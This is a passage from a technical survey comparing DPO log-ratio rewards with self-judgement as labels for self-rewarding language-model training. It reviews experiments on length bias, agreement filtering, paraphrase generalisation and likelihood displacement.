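The log-ratio's lead depends on the length penalty. Chen and colleagues switched the two corrections on and off in the first round with Zephyr:

| Log-ratio labels, round 1 | Length-controlled win rate | Average answer length in characters |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 13.3 | 2,570 |
| Replay only | 15.9 | 2,600 |
| Length penalty only | 18.9 | 2,109 |
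| Both | 19.0 | 1,848 |

Without either correction, the log-ratio run scored below self-judgement's 15.4. The penalty also has to be about the right size. With twice the chosen $\alpha$ and no replay, the win rate fell to 14.4 and the average answer shrank to 876 characters.

The same search for a length penalty returned $\alpha = 0$ for the self-judgement run, so its labels had no penalty. The integer scores may explain this. When several of the 16 answers share the top score, even a tiny penalty selects the shortest of them, and it likewise selects the longest of those that share the bottom score. The average length difference then jumps instead of changing smoothly, leaving the search no good middle value. After one round, Zephyr's raw win rate was 17.8% with self-judgement and 17.7% with DICE, so the log-ratio's first-round advantage on that model appears only in the length-adjusted win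 rate.

The self-judgement run had no replay, but the log-ratio scored higher even without replay. Its better round reached 18.9 on Zephyr and 26.9 on Llama 3, compared with 15.4 and 21.8 for self-judgement's better round.

The choice of evaluator could also favour the log-ratio, because DPO on UltraFeedback fits the log-ratio to GPT-4's ratings and GPT-4 Turbo judges AlpacaEval 2. But Chen and colleagues used Mistral Large to judge Arena-Hard, where the log-ratio led by 5 points on Zephyr and 11 on Llama 3. The log-ratio's fit to GPT-4's preferences is therefore unlikely to explain the whole lead.

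The judge is the weakest part of the comparison because it had no training in judging. Chen and colleagues suspect that its coarse scores provide little signal when most answers are good. Averaging the possible scores, weighted by their probabilities, helped small judges in earlier tests and might have narrowed the gap here. The experiment shows that a length-corrected log-ratio beats this particular form of self-judgement.

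### Accuracy on the model's own answers

The log-ratio matched GPT-4o's choice on 69.8% of the 500 pairs of Zephyr's answers that GPT-4o labelled for Chen and colleagues. The scalar model trained on the same data as the log-ratio model matched it on 62.4%, and a second scalar model, trained on 555,000 pairs, matched it on 65.6%. With only 500 pairs, the log-ratio's lead over the second scalar model could be chance, but its lead over the first is probably real.

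The pairs may favour the log-ratio because they come from DICE's own training data, where each pair consists of the answers that the length-corrected log-ratio scored highest and lowest out of 16. A scalar model might do better on the pairs that it separates most clearly. Randomly chosen pairs would be a fairer test. The comparison did not include self-judgement, so the 69.8% can't be used to tell whether self-judgement is more or less accurate.

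### Two more training comparisons

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Spread Preference Annotation*, found that log-ratio labels worked better than self-judgement labels, without any length penalty. They gave a fine-tuned Mistral 7B one round of DPO on 2,000 UltraFeedback pairs, which brought its length-controlled win rate to 9.0%. Then they trained it for three more rounds on its own answers, two per prompt. Log-ratio labels raised the win rate to 14.4%, self-judgement labels to 9.3%, and labels from PairRM, a separate reward model, to 11.9%.

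An uncorrected log-ratio won here but lost in the first round of DICE, possibly because of how the pairs were selected. Picking the highest and lowest of 16 answers exaggerates any bias in the score, including a preference for long answers, whereas two random answers usually differ less in length. Length still had some effect here, since the raw win rate rose to 19.9%, well above the length-controlled rate.

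Kim and colleagues also tested which reference model gives the best labels. One round of training raised the policy's score from 10.6 to 15.1 with the original fine-tuned model as the reference, to 13.7 with the previous round's policy, and to 12.8 with no reference. *Dr. SoW* also found that an earlier, less aligned reference works better than the previous checkpoint. DICE uses the previous checkpoint, so its results may understate how well the log-ratio can work after the first round.

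Wang, He and colleagues (2024), in *CREAM*, tested their models on science, common-sense and mathematics questions with known answers, which rules out bias from using a language model as evaluator. With Llama 3, self-judgement labels lowered average accuracy in the first round, while log-ratio labels raised it from 80.2% to 81.0%. Accuracy with log-ratio labels then fell to 80.7% in the second round. With Llama 2, log-ratio labels reduced accuracy from 49.4% to 48.0% in the first round and to 40.1% in the second.

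The log-ratio can therefore beat self-judgement and still be a poor source of labels. In these runs, the policy had been fine-tuned on about 3,400 example answers but had no preference training, so its first log-ratio reflected only the changes from that fine-tuning.

### A trained judge that disagrees with the log-ratio

In the comparison by Zhou and colleagues, the judge had the advantage in training. Their Mistral-7B judge learned from 2,000 examples of scoring, with scores from Llama-3-70B-Instruct, while the model in the log-ratio run got no judging examples. Both runs then had three rounds of DPO on self-labelled answers to Alpaca prompts. The length-controlled win rates were as follows:

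| Source of labels | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-judgement | 10.7 | 12.6 | 11.4 | 10.7 |
| Log-ratio | 10.7 | 10.4 | 12.5 | 14.2 |
| Skywork scalar reward model | 10.2 | 12.1 | 14.1 | 15.9 |
| Both signals combined (SCIR) | 10.8 | 14.5 | 18.5 | 24.9 |

The log-ratio run gained nothing in the first round, probably because its starting model had no preference training either. It improved after that, while the self-judgement run lost its early gain.

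The log-ratio also ranked answers more accurately than the judge on RewardBench. The judge was right on about 60% of the pairs with Mistral-7B-Instruct and about 50% with Mistral-7B, which is roughly chance. These figures leave out pairs the judge scored equally, so its coarse scale does not explain the low accuracy.

Zhou and colleagues also measured how often the two signals disagreed in the self-judgement run. On newly generated pairs, they disagreed 49.5% of the time after the first round, 50.3% after the second and 52.5% after the third. The rates were similar on pairs from the previous round, which the model had just trained on. On those pairs, the log-ratio mostly reproduces the training labels, which came from the same model's judgement one round earlier. So the model's new judgements differed from its earlier ones on about half of the pairs.

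### What an agreement rate can show

Suppose self-judgement ranks a share $p$ of pairs correctly and the log-ratio a share $q$, and their errors are independent. With only two answers to rank, the signals agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the agreement rate is

$$A = pq + (1-p)(1-q) = \tfrac{1}{2} + 2\left(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)\left(q - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

The second form shows that if either signal is no better than chance, the two agree 50% of the time, however accurate the other is. Zhou and colleagues' disagreement rates are what we would expect from a judge at chance, but we cannot tell from the rate alone which signal is at fault, or whether both are.

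Two useful signals can also disagree often. With $p = 0.6$ and $q = 0.7$, both are right on 42% of pairs and both are wrong on 12%, so they agree on 54%. The label is correct for $0.42/0.54$, or 78%, of the pairs on which they agree. Keeping only those pairs raises label accuracy from the log-ratio's 70% to 78%, but discards 46% of the data. The log-ratio is still right on 61% of the discarded pairs.

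Shared errors raise the agreement rate and make agreement less informative. The table keeps the same two accuracies but lets the signals make more of their mistakes on the same pairs:

| | Independent errors | Some shared errors | As many shared errors as possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 42% | 50% | 60% |
| Both wrong | 12% | 20% | 30% |
| Agreement rate | 54% | 70% | 90% |
| Accuracy where they agree | 78% | 71% | 67% |

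In the last column, the labels on pairs where the signals agree are less accurate than those from the log-ratio alone. For these two accuracies, filtering by agreement stops helping once the agreement rate reaches 75%. High agreement can therefore be a warning sign when a developer knows that neither signal is very accurate.

In practice, the two signals are likely to share errors because both come from the same weights. Self-rewarding training also links them directly, since DPO fits the log-ratio to the judge's labels, including the wrong ones.

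The accuracy on agreed pairs also follows from the three rates without assuming independence:

$$\text{accuracy where they agree} = \frac{A + p + q - 1}{2A}$$

If the judge is right exactly half the time, accuracy on the agreed pairs exceeds $q$ only when the signals agree on fewer than half of the pairs. Zhou and colleagues report that on RewardBench, agreed pairs were more accurate than either signal alone. So for Mistral-7B, either the judge was slightly more accurate than the rounded 50%, or the two signals tended to fail on different pairs. A developer with a few hundred labelled pairs can measure accuracy on the agreed pairs directly.

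### Training on agreed pairs

Zhou and colleagues built self-consistent internal rewards (SCIR) on this idea. For each pair of answers, the program computes two probabilities that the first is better, one from the log-ratio and one from the judge. It averages the judge's probability over two prompts and both answer orders. DPO trains only on pairs where both signals favour the same answer. An additional loss pulls the two probabilities together, using only predictions with more than 70% confidence as targets. The program recomputes the labels at each training step, so they change with the policy.

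SCIR's final win rate of 24.9 is far above the 14.2 for the log-ratio alone, but the filter accounts for only part of the difference. Zhou and colleagues repeated the last round, which started at 18.5, removing one component at a time. The win rate reached 22.4 without the filter that selects agreed pairs and 22.7 without the consistency loss. Removing the length correction, the extra judge prompts or an adjustment to the reference model lowered the final win rate by 1.1 to 1.5 points. All of these variants started from a model that had already had two rounds of full SCIR, so they cannot show what filtering alone would have achieved from the beginning.

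Because the consistency loss rewards the signals for agreeing, they can come to agree by adopting each other's mistakes. Zhou and colleagues' RewardBench results suggest that this did not happen to a harmful degree, because SCIR's agreed pairs were more accurate than the pairs from ordinary self-rewarding training. With Mistral-7B-Instruct, their accuracy also rose from round to round. A developer who uses such a loss still needs outside labels to check for shared mistakes.

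Wang and colleagues use agreement between checkpoints instead of agreement between signals. They rank five answers per prompt twice, once by the current policy's log-ratio and once by the previous policy's, and average the agreement over all prompts into a consistency rate $C$. DPO trains on each label with weight $C$ and on the reversed label with weight $1-C$, so low consistency softens every label in the dataset.

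In ordinary self-rewarding training with Llama 3, the log-ratios of the first two checkpoints ranked a pair of answers the same way only 39% of the time. With labels softened according to the measured consistency, final accuracy was 83.4% instead of 80.7% on Llama 3, and 50.5% instead of 40.1% on Llama 2. A fixed weight, chosen by trying several values, gave 81.3% on Llama 3 and 50.0% on Llama 2. Almost all of the benefit on Llama 2 therefore came from softening the labels, not from measuring their consistency.

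Kim and colleagues soften only the 10% of labels in which the policy has the least confidence. This raised their win rate from 14.4 to 14.7, and to 15.4 when they estimated confidence with an extrapolated model, which exaggerates the difference between the current policy and its reference. Their approach needs no judge and adds almost no computation, so it is a sensible baseline for any filter that uses a judge.

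### A reward from the likelihood alone

Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist Reward Models*, compare prompting with a different reward from the model's token probabilities. It has no reference model, so it is not the log-ratio. They start from the logits, the raw scores that a model turns into probabilities, and treat each logit as an estimate of the future reward after choosing that token. The reward of a single token is then

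$$\hat r(s_t, y_t) = \alpha \log \pi(y_t \mid s_t) + V(s_t) - V(s_{t+1})$$

where $s_t$ is the text before token $t$, $\alpha$ is now a temperature, and $V(s)$ is $\alpha$ times the logarithm of the sum of $e^{\text{logit}/\alpha}$ over the vocabulary. Over a whole answer, every $V$ except the first cancels, which leaves

$$\hat r(x,y) = \alpha \log \pi(y \mid x) + V(x)$$

$V(x)$ is the same for every answer to the prompt, so this reward ranks answers by their total log-likelihood. Li and colleagues prove that its preferences come close to the true ones if the model closely imitates an expert whose writing is optimal for the true reward, apart from some randomness. Their error bound grows with the answer's length. The assumption about the expert is strong for a model trained on ordinary text, which includes people's mistakes.

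In their experiments, Li and colleagues use a weighted total instead of the plain one. For RM-Bench, token $t$ has weight $0.93^{t-1}$, with a minimum of 0.03, so the first 49 tokens together count as much as roughly the next 460. This limits the disadvantage of long answers, but the $V$ terms no longer cancel and the simple formula no longer holds exactly.

They compared this reward with three ways of prompting the same model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, none of which allowed written reasoning:

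| Signal | Chat | Mathematics | Code | Safety | Easy | Hard | Published average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted likelihood reward | 84.7% | 56.7% | 53.2% | 91.2% | 86.9% | 49.4% | 70.2% |
| "Yes" or "No" for one answer | 60.1% | 58.5% | 36.8% | 86.4% | 70.7% | 57.8% | 64.6% |
| Choice between two answers | 55.1% | 50.8% | 50.6% | 80.4% | 70.3% | 51.7% | 61.4% |
| Score from 1 to 10 | 42.7% | 29.8% | 15.5% | 75.5% | 57.7% | 57.7% | 44.2% |

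Most of the likelihood reward's lead comes from chat. The "Yes" or "No" judge was better in mathematics and on Hard comparisons, where the worse answer is more elaborate, so it seems less easily misled by style. The very low scores for code suggest that ties counted as errors.

On RM-Bench, a model's average over the four domains should equal its average over the three difficulty levels. The two published averages match for the paper's scalar models but differ by 2 to 12 points for its prompted judges. The likelihood reward scores higher on either average, but the size of its lead is uncertain.

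Li and colleagues set the token weights separately for each benchmark, which may have helped their method. On Multifaceted-Bench, which tests whether answers match a user's stated preferences, the likelihood reward averaged 59.3%, and asking the model to choose between two answers averaged 56.9%. On RMGAP, a likelihood score of this kind did worse than the same model's "Yes" probability. Which method scores higher depends on the benchmark and the judging format.

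Instructions can also steer the likelihood reward. It ranked 76.9% of academic pairs correctly with a system prompt for an academic setting, but only 32.0% with one for literature and art. A developer can change the reward's criterion without retraining, much as with a judge, but the effect on the ranking is harder to predict from the prompt's wording than it is with a judge.

Reinforcement learning on this reward raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average score on five mathematics benchmarks from 33.0 to 38.8. The experiment had no self-judgement run for comparison. Kim and colleagues' test of reference models is more relevant to the log-ratio. In that test, the policy trained on labels computed without a reference model was the weakest.

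### Newer judges

All the judges in these comparisons are from the 2023 and 2024 generations of models. Their age matters more for self-judgement than for the log-ratio, because small models such as Qwen3 4B have since become much better at judging. The log-ratio would need to improve a great deal to keep its lead over a judge of that quality.

*Reinforcement Learning with Comparative Evidence for Social Intelligence* (2026) uses self-judgement as a baseline for its own method, with a more recent model, Qwen3.5-9B. A frozen copy of the starting model judges the policy's answers one at a time, without access to the correct labels or the other answer options. It replies "Yes" or "No", which gives a reward of 1 or 0. The baseline and the paper's method share the starting model, data budget, training settings and KL penalty, and differ only in the task reward.

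That design would also suit a comparison with the log-ratio. The comparison would need the right reference checkpoint for Qwen3.5-9B and, to avoid ties, a judge that gives finer scores than 0 and 1.

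## Where the log-ratio ranks wrongly

The log-ratio did better than self-judgement in all four training experiments, but it still makes many mistakes. In DICE, it disagreed with GPT-4o on about three pairs in ten. Some of its errors are systematic. It often misranks answers worded differently from the training data and tends to overrate long ones. Researchers have mostly studied these errors by comparing the log-ratio with a scalar reward model trained on the same pairs.

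### The gap to scalar reward models

Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, made the first systematic comparison. They fine-tuned three models on each of three preference datasets (UltraFeedback, Chatbot Arena and HH-RLHF), once as a scalar model and once with DPO. They then tested both signals on held-out pairs from the same dataset and on pairs from five other datasets. These are the average accuracies over the three training sets:

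| Model | Same dataset, scalar | Same dataset, log-ratio | Other datasets, scalar | Other datasets, log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 74.5% | 73.4% | 64.0% | 60.3% |
| Gemma 7B | 77.8% | 78.8% | 67.5% | 66.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 77.6% | 77.8% | 67.3% | 64.1% |

On the same dataset, neither signal was consistently more accurate. On the other datasets, the scalar model was more accurate in over 90% of the experiments. The log-ratio's accuracy was 3 points lower on average and 7 points lower at worst.

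How much the log-ratio trails depends on how different the test pairs are from the training pairs. When Gemma 2B was trained on HH-RLHF, the log-ratio trailed by about 5 points on Chatbot Arena and on Nectar, another chat dataset. When the same model was trained on Chatbot Arena, the log-ratio led by about one point on UltraFeedback and Nectar.

Lin and colleagues also changed the prompts and the answers separately. In one test, they trained the log-ratio and the scalar model on summaries of Reddit posts and had them rank summaries of news articles. In the other, they trained both on UltraFeedback and had them rank Llama 3 8B's answers to UltraFeedback prompts. The log-ratio ranked less accurately in both tests. The second test is closer to self-labelling, where the answers change whenever the policy does.

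Labels from the log-ratio also trained a weaker model than labels from the scalar model did. Gemma 2B had a length-controlled win rate of 10.1% after its first DPO training. Two more rounds on its own answers raised this to 13.9% with the scalar model's labels and to 11.1% with the log-ratio's. Each round paired the best and worst of eight answers without a length penalty. DICE also gained little in its first round when it ran without its length penalty and replay, so a length correction might have narrowed the gap between the two results.

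### Why a paraphrase can lose reward

In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues looked for the cause of the gap. They asked how one training step on a pair changes the reward of some other answer, $\bar y$, to a prompt $\bar x$. To simplify the algebra, they assumed that training changes only the model's last layer.

For a scalar model, the change is

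$$\Delta r(\bar x, \bar y) = \eta\, g\, \big\langle h_{\bar x, \bar y},\; h_{x, y_w} - h_{x, y_l} \big\rangle$$

Here $h$ is the model's internal vector after processing a prompt and an answer, $\eta$ is the learning rate, and $g$ is a positive weight that is larger when the model ranks the training pair badly. The reward of $\bar y$ rises if its vector is more similar to the preferred answer's than to the rejected answer's. Texts with similar meanings tend to have similar vectors, so the reward of a paraphrase of the preferred answer usually rises.

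For the log-ratio, the change is a sum over pairs of tokens, with one token $a$ from the new answer and one token $b$ from the training answer. Each term is the similarity of the two contexts multiplied by a coefficient:

$$\rho = \mathbb{1}[a = b] - p(a) - q(b) + \sum_{v} p(v)\, q(v)$$

The model's next-token distribution is $p$ at that point in the training answer and $q$ at that point in the new answer. The first term is 1 if the tokens are identical and 0 otherwise. If the contexts are similar, a positive $\rho$ for a token from the preferred answer raises the new answer's reward, and a negative $\rho$ lowers it.

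Suppose the preferred answer is "yes", and in both contexts the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.6 and "certainly" 0.3, with the rest spread thinly over other words. The sum at the end is then about 0.45, and the coefficients are

- "yes": $1 - 0.6 - 0.6 + 0.45 = 0.25$
- "certainly": $0 - 0.3 - 0.6 + 0.45 = -0.45$
- an unrelated word with a probability near zero: $0 - 0 - 0.6 + 0.45 = -0.15$

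The probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to one, so training on "yes" makes it more likely only by making other tokens less likely. "Certainly" is the main competitor of "yes", so its reward falls more than that of an irrelevant word. Training also lowers the probability of the rejected answer, "no", which makes "never" more likely. After enough steps, the log-ratio can rank "never" above "certainly" although every training label favoured agreement.

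### What the theorem proves

Razin and colleagues also proved that the log-ratio can fail completely on new words. Their theorem still assumes that only the last layer changes, and adds three assumptions: every training answer is a single token, both kinds of reward model can fit the training pairs perfectly, and the learning rate is small enough. Each test pair consists of two tokens that never appeared as training answers.

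Under these conditions, the log-ratio's accuracy stays at exactly 50% throughout training. The last layer has a separate row of weights for each token, and training changes only the rows of tokens that appear as answers. The two test tokens are not among these, so their log-probabilities change only because the other tokens' probabilities change, and both change by the same amount. Their log-ratios therefore stay equal, and a tie counts as half right.

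The scalar model uses one set of output weights for all answers, so it can apply what it learned to new tokens. Given enough training, it correctly ranks every pair that the *max-margin separator* ranks correctly. This separator is the direction in the space of internal vectors that divides the preferred training answers from the rejected ones by the widest margin. The theorem therefore guarantees correct rankings only if the internal vectors encode the relevant difference in meaning.

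### The agree-or-disagree test

Razin and colleagues tested whether the problem persists when, as in practice, answers have many tokens and training changes every layer. They prompted the model to say whether it agrees with a statement. The preferred answers expressed agreement, such as "A truthful reply is yes", and the rejected ones expressed disagreement, such as "My judgement: never". There were only four answers of each kind, and the test included paraphrases such as "My response would be absolutely" and "I lean toward nope".

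| Answers | Prompts | Scalar | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Training and new | 100% | 100% |
| Paraphrased | Training | 100% | 2.2% |
| Paraphrased | New | 100% | 1.9% |

The figures are averages over four models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. An accuracy of 2% is much worse than guessing and means that the log-ratio almost always ranked disagreement higher. This is the reversal that the coefficients make possible. But the training set was extremely narrow, with eight short answers repeated over 50 passes. Ordinary preference data has far more varied wording, so the effect there should be weaker.

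### Chat, mathematics and code

For a more realistic test, the same team trained six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on 2,000 pairs from UltraFeedback. GPT-4.1 paraphrased the test answers or translated them into French or Spanish to produce a *token-level shift*, a change in wording but not in meaning. The mathematics and code pairs were a *domain shift*, a change in the kind of task. In a second experiment, the team trained on RewardMATH, a set of mathematics pairs, and treated RewardBench's mathematics pairs as the token-level shift. The table also includes generative verifiers trained on the same pairs.

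| Training data | Test pairs | Scalar | Yes/No verifier | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Same dataset | 75.2% | 71.4% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback | Token-level shift | 66.5% | 66.6% | 60.2% |
| UltraFeedback | Domain shift | 62.1% | 61.6% | 72.0% |
| RewardMATH | Same dataset | 97.1% | 97.9% | 97.2% |
| RewardMATH | Token-level shift | 98.8% | 91.8% | 51.5% |
| RewardMATH | Domain shift | 50.5% | 56.3% | 51.7% |

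The UltraFeedback rows show that the log-ratio is less accurate on new chat answers, but they don't show that paraphrasing hurts it more, because the scalar model loses 8.7 points from the first row to the second and the log-ratio loses only 4.4. Razin and colleagues argue that ordinary test answers already involve a token-level shift, since they resemble the training answers in meaning but use different words. That would explain why the log-ratio is so far behind in the first row. The RewardMATH rows are clearer evidence, because both signals start at 97% and only the log-ratio falls to chance.

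The log-ratio's 10-point deficit on UltraFeedback itself is also much larger than the one Lin and colleagues found. They trained on roughly 100,000 UltraFeedback pairs instead of 2,000, which may have exposed the model to enough different wordings to make up for most of the weakness. A developer whose policy has had a full round of DPO can probably expect a gap closer to theirs.

The domain-shift row for UltraFeedback favours the log-ratio by almost 10 points. The cause is unknown, and Razin and colleagues leave it to future work. The separate results for each test set narrow down the possibilities:

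| Training data | Test pairs | Scalar | Yes/No verifier | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | RewardBench mathematics | 51.3% | 49.7% | 73.7% |
| UltraFeedback | RewardMATH | 59.4% | 56.5% | 59.3% |
| UltraFeedback | RewardBench code | 75.4% | 78.6% | 83.0% |
| RewardMATH | RewardBench code | 60.4% | 64.5% | 74.0% |
| RewardMATH | UltraFeedback | 48.7% | 54.0% | 47.5% |

In mathematics, the log-ratio leads on RewardBench but ties with the scalar model on RewardMATH. Its lead may arise because chat training happened to favour the style of human-written solutions, which are the correct ones in RewardBench. The model is unlikely to have learned to check proofs from chat data, since the log-ratio's accuracy on the same RewardBench pairs was only 51.5% after training on mathematics problems.

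The lead in code looks more solid because it appears with both training sets. This is possibly because RewardBench compares a correct program with a buggy version, so the two answers may share most of their tokens. The log-ratios of the shared tokens then largely cancel, and the ranking depends on the few tokens that differ. A scalar model has to detect the same small difference from one vector for the whole program. This could also explain why the log-ratio beat matched scalar models on RM-Bench's chat pairs, where the wrong answer often contains a single inserted error. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, but a developer could do so by comparing the two signals on code pairs with small and large edits.

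The near-chance averages for RewardMATH training are also misleading, because accuracy varies by category. Both signals do worse than chance on chat, but the log-ratio reaches 74% on code. Neither signal is suitable for labelling chat answers when the model has been trained only on mathematics.

### What the verifiers imply for self-judgement

The trained verifiers behave much like scalar models. They rank paraphrases more accurately than the log-ratio does, including all of those in the agree-or-disagree test, but share the scalar models' weakness on RewardBench's mathematics pairs. This similarity comes from how they are trained. A verifier takes the answer as input and outputs either "Yes" or "No", so a training step changes the probabilities of those two words without directly making any wording of the answer more or less likely. Its score depends on the answer mainly through the model's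 internal vector.

Self-judgement uses the same kind of output, so it should also avoid the competition between paraphrases. This is a reason to prefer it when a policy's new answers mean much the same as the training answers but are worded differently.

But these verifiers learned from thousands of correctly labelled examples, while many policies that judge their own answers have not been trained to judge. The analysis describes how training on one answer affects another, but it can't predict how accurate a judge is before it is trained to judge, or how its verdicts change when DPO trains the shared weights for a different purpose. An untrained judge can also respond to superficial features for reasons unrelated to this mechanism. Settling the question would require testing a DPO policy's log-ratio and its own verbal verdicts on the same paraphrased pairs.

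### The argument from the generation-verification gap

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) offer a rival explanation in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*. They argue that because the log-ratio belongs to a model that also writes answers, fitting it amounts to learning how to generate good answers. A scalar model only has to learn to recognise good answers, which is often simpler and therefore takes less data.

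Of three kinds of reward model trained on the same summarisation data, the scalar model was the most accurate on held-out pairs, followed by the policy's log-likelihood without a reference model, then DPO's log-ratio. The order was the same when the models were used to pick the best of many sampled summaries. A scalar model much smaller than the policy picked summaries about as well as one of the policy's size, which suggests that recognising a good summary is fairly easy.

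Swamy and colleagues then tested two tasks where recognition should be no easier than generation. In their usual set-up, a scalar model ranks 25 of a DPO policy's answers per prompt, and the policy is trained further on the best and worst. On ordinary summaries, this extra round improved the win rate, although the scalar model had learned from the same preference data as the policy. On two-word summaries, the improvement was at most about one point. There was also no improvement when the measure of quality was word overlap with a human summary, which a scorer can compute only if it has that summary. These results fit the hypothesis, but they concern the quality of trained policies, not the accuracy of a log-ratio.

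Razin and colleagues reply that a log-ratio can rank correct answers above incorrect ones even when the policy is unable to write the correct ones. Suppose a developer wants every correct answer to score at least $\delta$ above every incorrect one. Multiplying the reference model's probability of each correct answer by $e^{\delta/\beta}$ and then rescaling gives a policy whose log-ratio does this for every pair. With $\beta = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.2$, the factor is 7.4. If the reference model gives correct answers a total probability of one in a billion, the new policy gives them at most 7.4 in a billion, so it still almost never writes one.

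The proof shows that such a policy exists, but not that training will find it. To test whether it would, the team used Hamiltonian cycles, which are closed routes that visit every point of a network once. They trained Pythia-1B on 1,000 pairs, each with a valid and an invalid route through a network of ten points. On new networks, the log-ratio ranked 99.3% of pairs correctly and the scalar model 98.0%. The policy also wrote one route for every training and test network, and none of these routes was valid.

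This is strong evidence that the log-ratio doesn't need a capable generator, but the gap between generating and recognising may still matter in ordinary text. Razin and colleagues accept that it may explain why DPO policies do worse than policies trained by reinforcement learning on a scalar reward. For labelling, the token-level explanation is better supported, because it correctly predicts failures on paraphrases. The team also showed with Llama 3.1 8B that the gap between the log-ratio and the scalar model remains after removing the reference model, or after giving the scalar model the internal vectors of every token in the answer.

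### Length

The log-ratio is a sum over tokens, so a small average gain per token becomes a large total in a long answer. At 0.02 per token, a 100-token answer totals 2 and a 400-token answer totals 8. With $\beta = 0.1$, the longer answer's reward is 0.6 higher, which gives it a 65% chance of being preferred under the Bradley-Terry model, even though both answers have the same average gain per token.

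The problem is worse for on-policy answers. When a policy writes an answer, the expected log-ratio of each new token is the KL divergence between the policy's and the reference model's next-token distributions. This is never negative, so the total tends to grow with length. For answers from other sources, the expected log-ratio can be negative.

Measurements by Park and colleagues (2024), reviewed in *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), match this reasoning. The log-ratio of DPO policies was only weakly related to length on pairs from the training distribution, but strongly related to it on the policies' own answers. A length penalty during DPO shortened the answers, but length still explained 19% to 37% of the variation in the log-ratio on those answers in 11 of 12 set-ups. Testing the log-ratio on held-out preference data can therefore miss much of the length bias that will affect its labels.

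The bias is especially harmful in long reasoning. *LaSeR* (2025) plots the running log-ratio of 32 solutions that Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B wrote to one competition problem, with Qwen2.5-7B as the reference model. The log-ratio rose with the number of tokens in all 32, and longer solutions tended to end with higher totals. Wrong solutions are generally longer than correct ones in such tasks, so the log-ratio would tend to favour the wrong ones. The plot covers only one problem, but the mechanism is general.

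*Limite 1B* (2026), a technical report on a small language model, describes a simple remedy, which is to average the log-ratio over tokens during DPO. The loss multiplies this average by $\beta = 5$, which for a 50-token answer is equivalent to using $\beta = 0.1$ on the sum. SimPO also averages over tokens but uses no reference model, while DICE keeps the sum and subtracts a penalty for each character.

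Averaging can also overcorrect. If training leaves the token probabilities in the second half of an 80-token answer unchanged, those 40 tokens add nothing to the total log-ratio but halve the average. This is appropriate if the tokens are padding, but not if they contain a necessary explanation that the reference model could already write. A developer should therefore check both the total and the average on labelled on-policy pairs of different lengths.

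Scalar models can also have length bias. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tests them on GSM8K mathematics solutions, some of which a language model had rewritten to be at least two or three times longer. An 8B Skywork model built on Qwen was biased against long solutions, picking the correct solution 84.9% of the time when it was the concise one and 71.0% when it was the verbose one. The paper's correction for length raised the second figure to 81.4% and barely changed the first. An older DeBERTa model had the opposite bias, picking the correct solution 49.5% of the time when it was concise and 83.7% when it was verbose. A scalar model's bias has to come from its training, whereas the log-ratio's sum favours long on-policy answers even when the preference data doesn't.

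### Ranking by likelihood is a different test

Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, report that most preference-trained models rank fewer than 60% of pairs correctly on common datasets. They count a pair as correct if the preferred answer is more likely under the policy, without subtracting the reference model's log-probabilities, so their result doesn't contradict the much higher log-ratio accuracies on RewardBench.

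On the validation pairs of AlpacaFarm, a dataset of human preferences, Tulu 2 7B ranked 42% correctly by total likelihood and 53% by average likelihood per token. Zephyr 7B ranked 42% and 54% correctly. Preferred answers are often longer, which lowers their total likelihood and partly explains why both models were below chance on that measure. With perfect training on the true preferences, both models could have exceeded 95% accuracy for typical values of $\beta$.

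DPO fixes few of the rankings that the reference model gets wrong by likelihood. When Chen, Malladi and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B on HH-RLHF, the model ranked fewer than 10% of these pairs correctly at the point of lowest validation loss. It mostly increased its margin on pairs that it already ranked correctly.

The reason is that DPO rewards a relative change. Let $c$ be the amount by which the rejected answer's log-probability exceeds the preferred answer's under the reference model. The policy makes the preferred answer more likely only if the loss on that pair falls to

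$$-\log \sigma(\beta c)$$

With $\beta = 0.1$ and $c = 10$, the loss has to fall from 0.69 to below 0.31 before the policy is more likely to write the preferred answer than the rejected one. With $c = 50$, which is easy to reach with long answers, it has to fall below 0.007. But the log-ratio ranks the pair correctly as soon as the loss drops below 0.69, so it ranks a pair with $c = 10$ and a loss of 0.5 correctly even though the policy is still more likely to write the rejected answer.

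Chen, Malladi and colleagues consider likelihood more important in practice because people sample from the policy, not from the ratio. That is a good reason to use likelihood to study what a policy will write, but their result supports keeping the reference model for labelling.

### When both answers become less likely

DPO tends to lower the probability of both answers in a pair, which researchers call *likelihood displacement*. The log-ratio still ranks the training pair correctly, but other answers gain the lost probability. In the earlier example, where the preferred answer had a log-ratio of −5, an unlabelled answer with a log-ratio of 1 would rank above it.

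*Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) traces the problem to the loss, which depends only on the two labelled answers and doesn't account for the rest of the distribution. In the paper's analysis, displacement is concentrated on a few outlier tokens. The paper adds a term to the loss that mainly corrects tokens with low likelihood.

Displacement is also more likely when the two answers are similar to the model. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) discusses CHES, a score that measures this similarity by comparing the model's internal vectors for the two answers. In an earlier study by Razin and colleagues, removing the pairs that CHES flagged could reduce displacement more than adding ordinary fine-tuning on the preferred answers. Two samples from one policy are often similar, so this filter may be useful in self-labelling, but it may also discard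 informative pairs, such as two programs that differ by one bug.

Other remedies keep the difficult pairs. DPO-Positive, cited in *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026), stops the preferred answer's likelihood from falling. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) proposes MixDPO, which changes how the model trains on difficult pairs. The paper reports that MixDPO consistently did better than DPO-Positive and than DPO with an added likelihood term when training Llama 3 8B on UltraFeedback. The comparison measures the trained policy's alignment, so a developer can't use it to determine which method produces the most accurate log-ratio.

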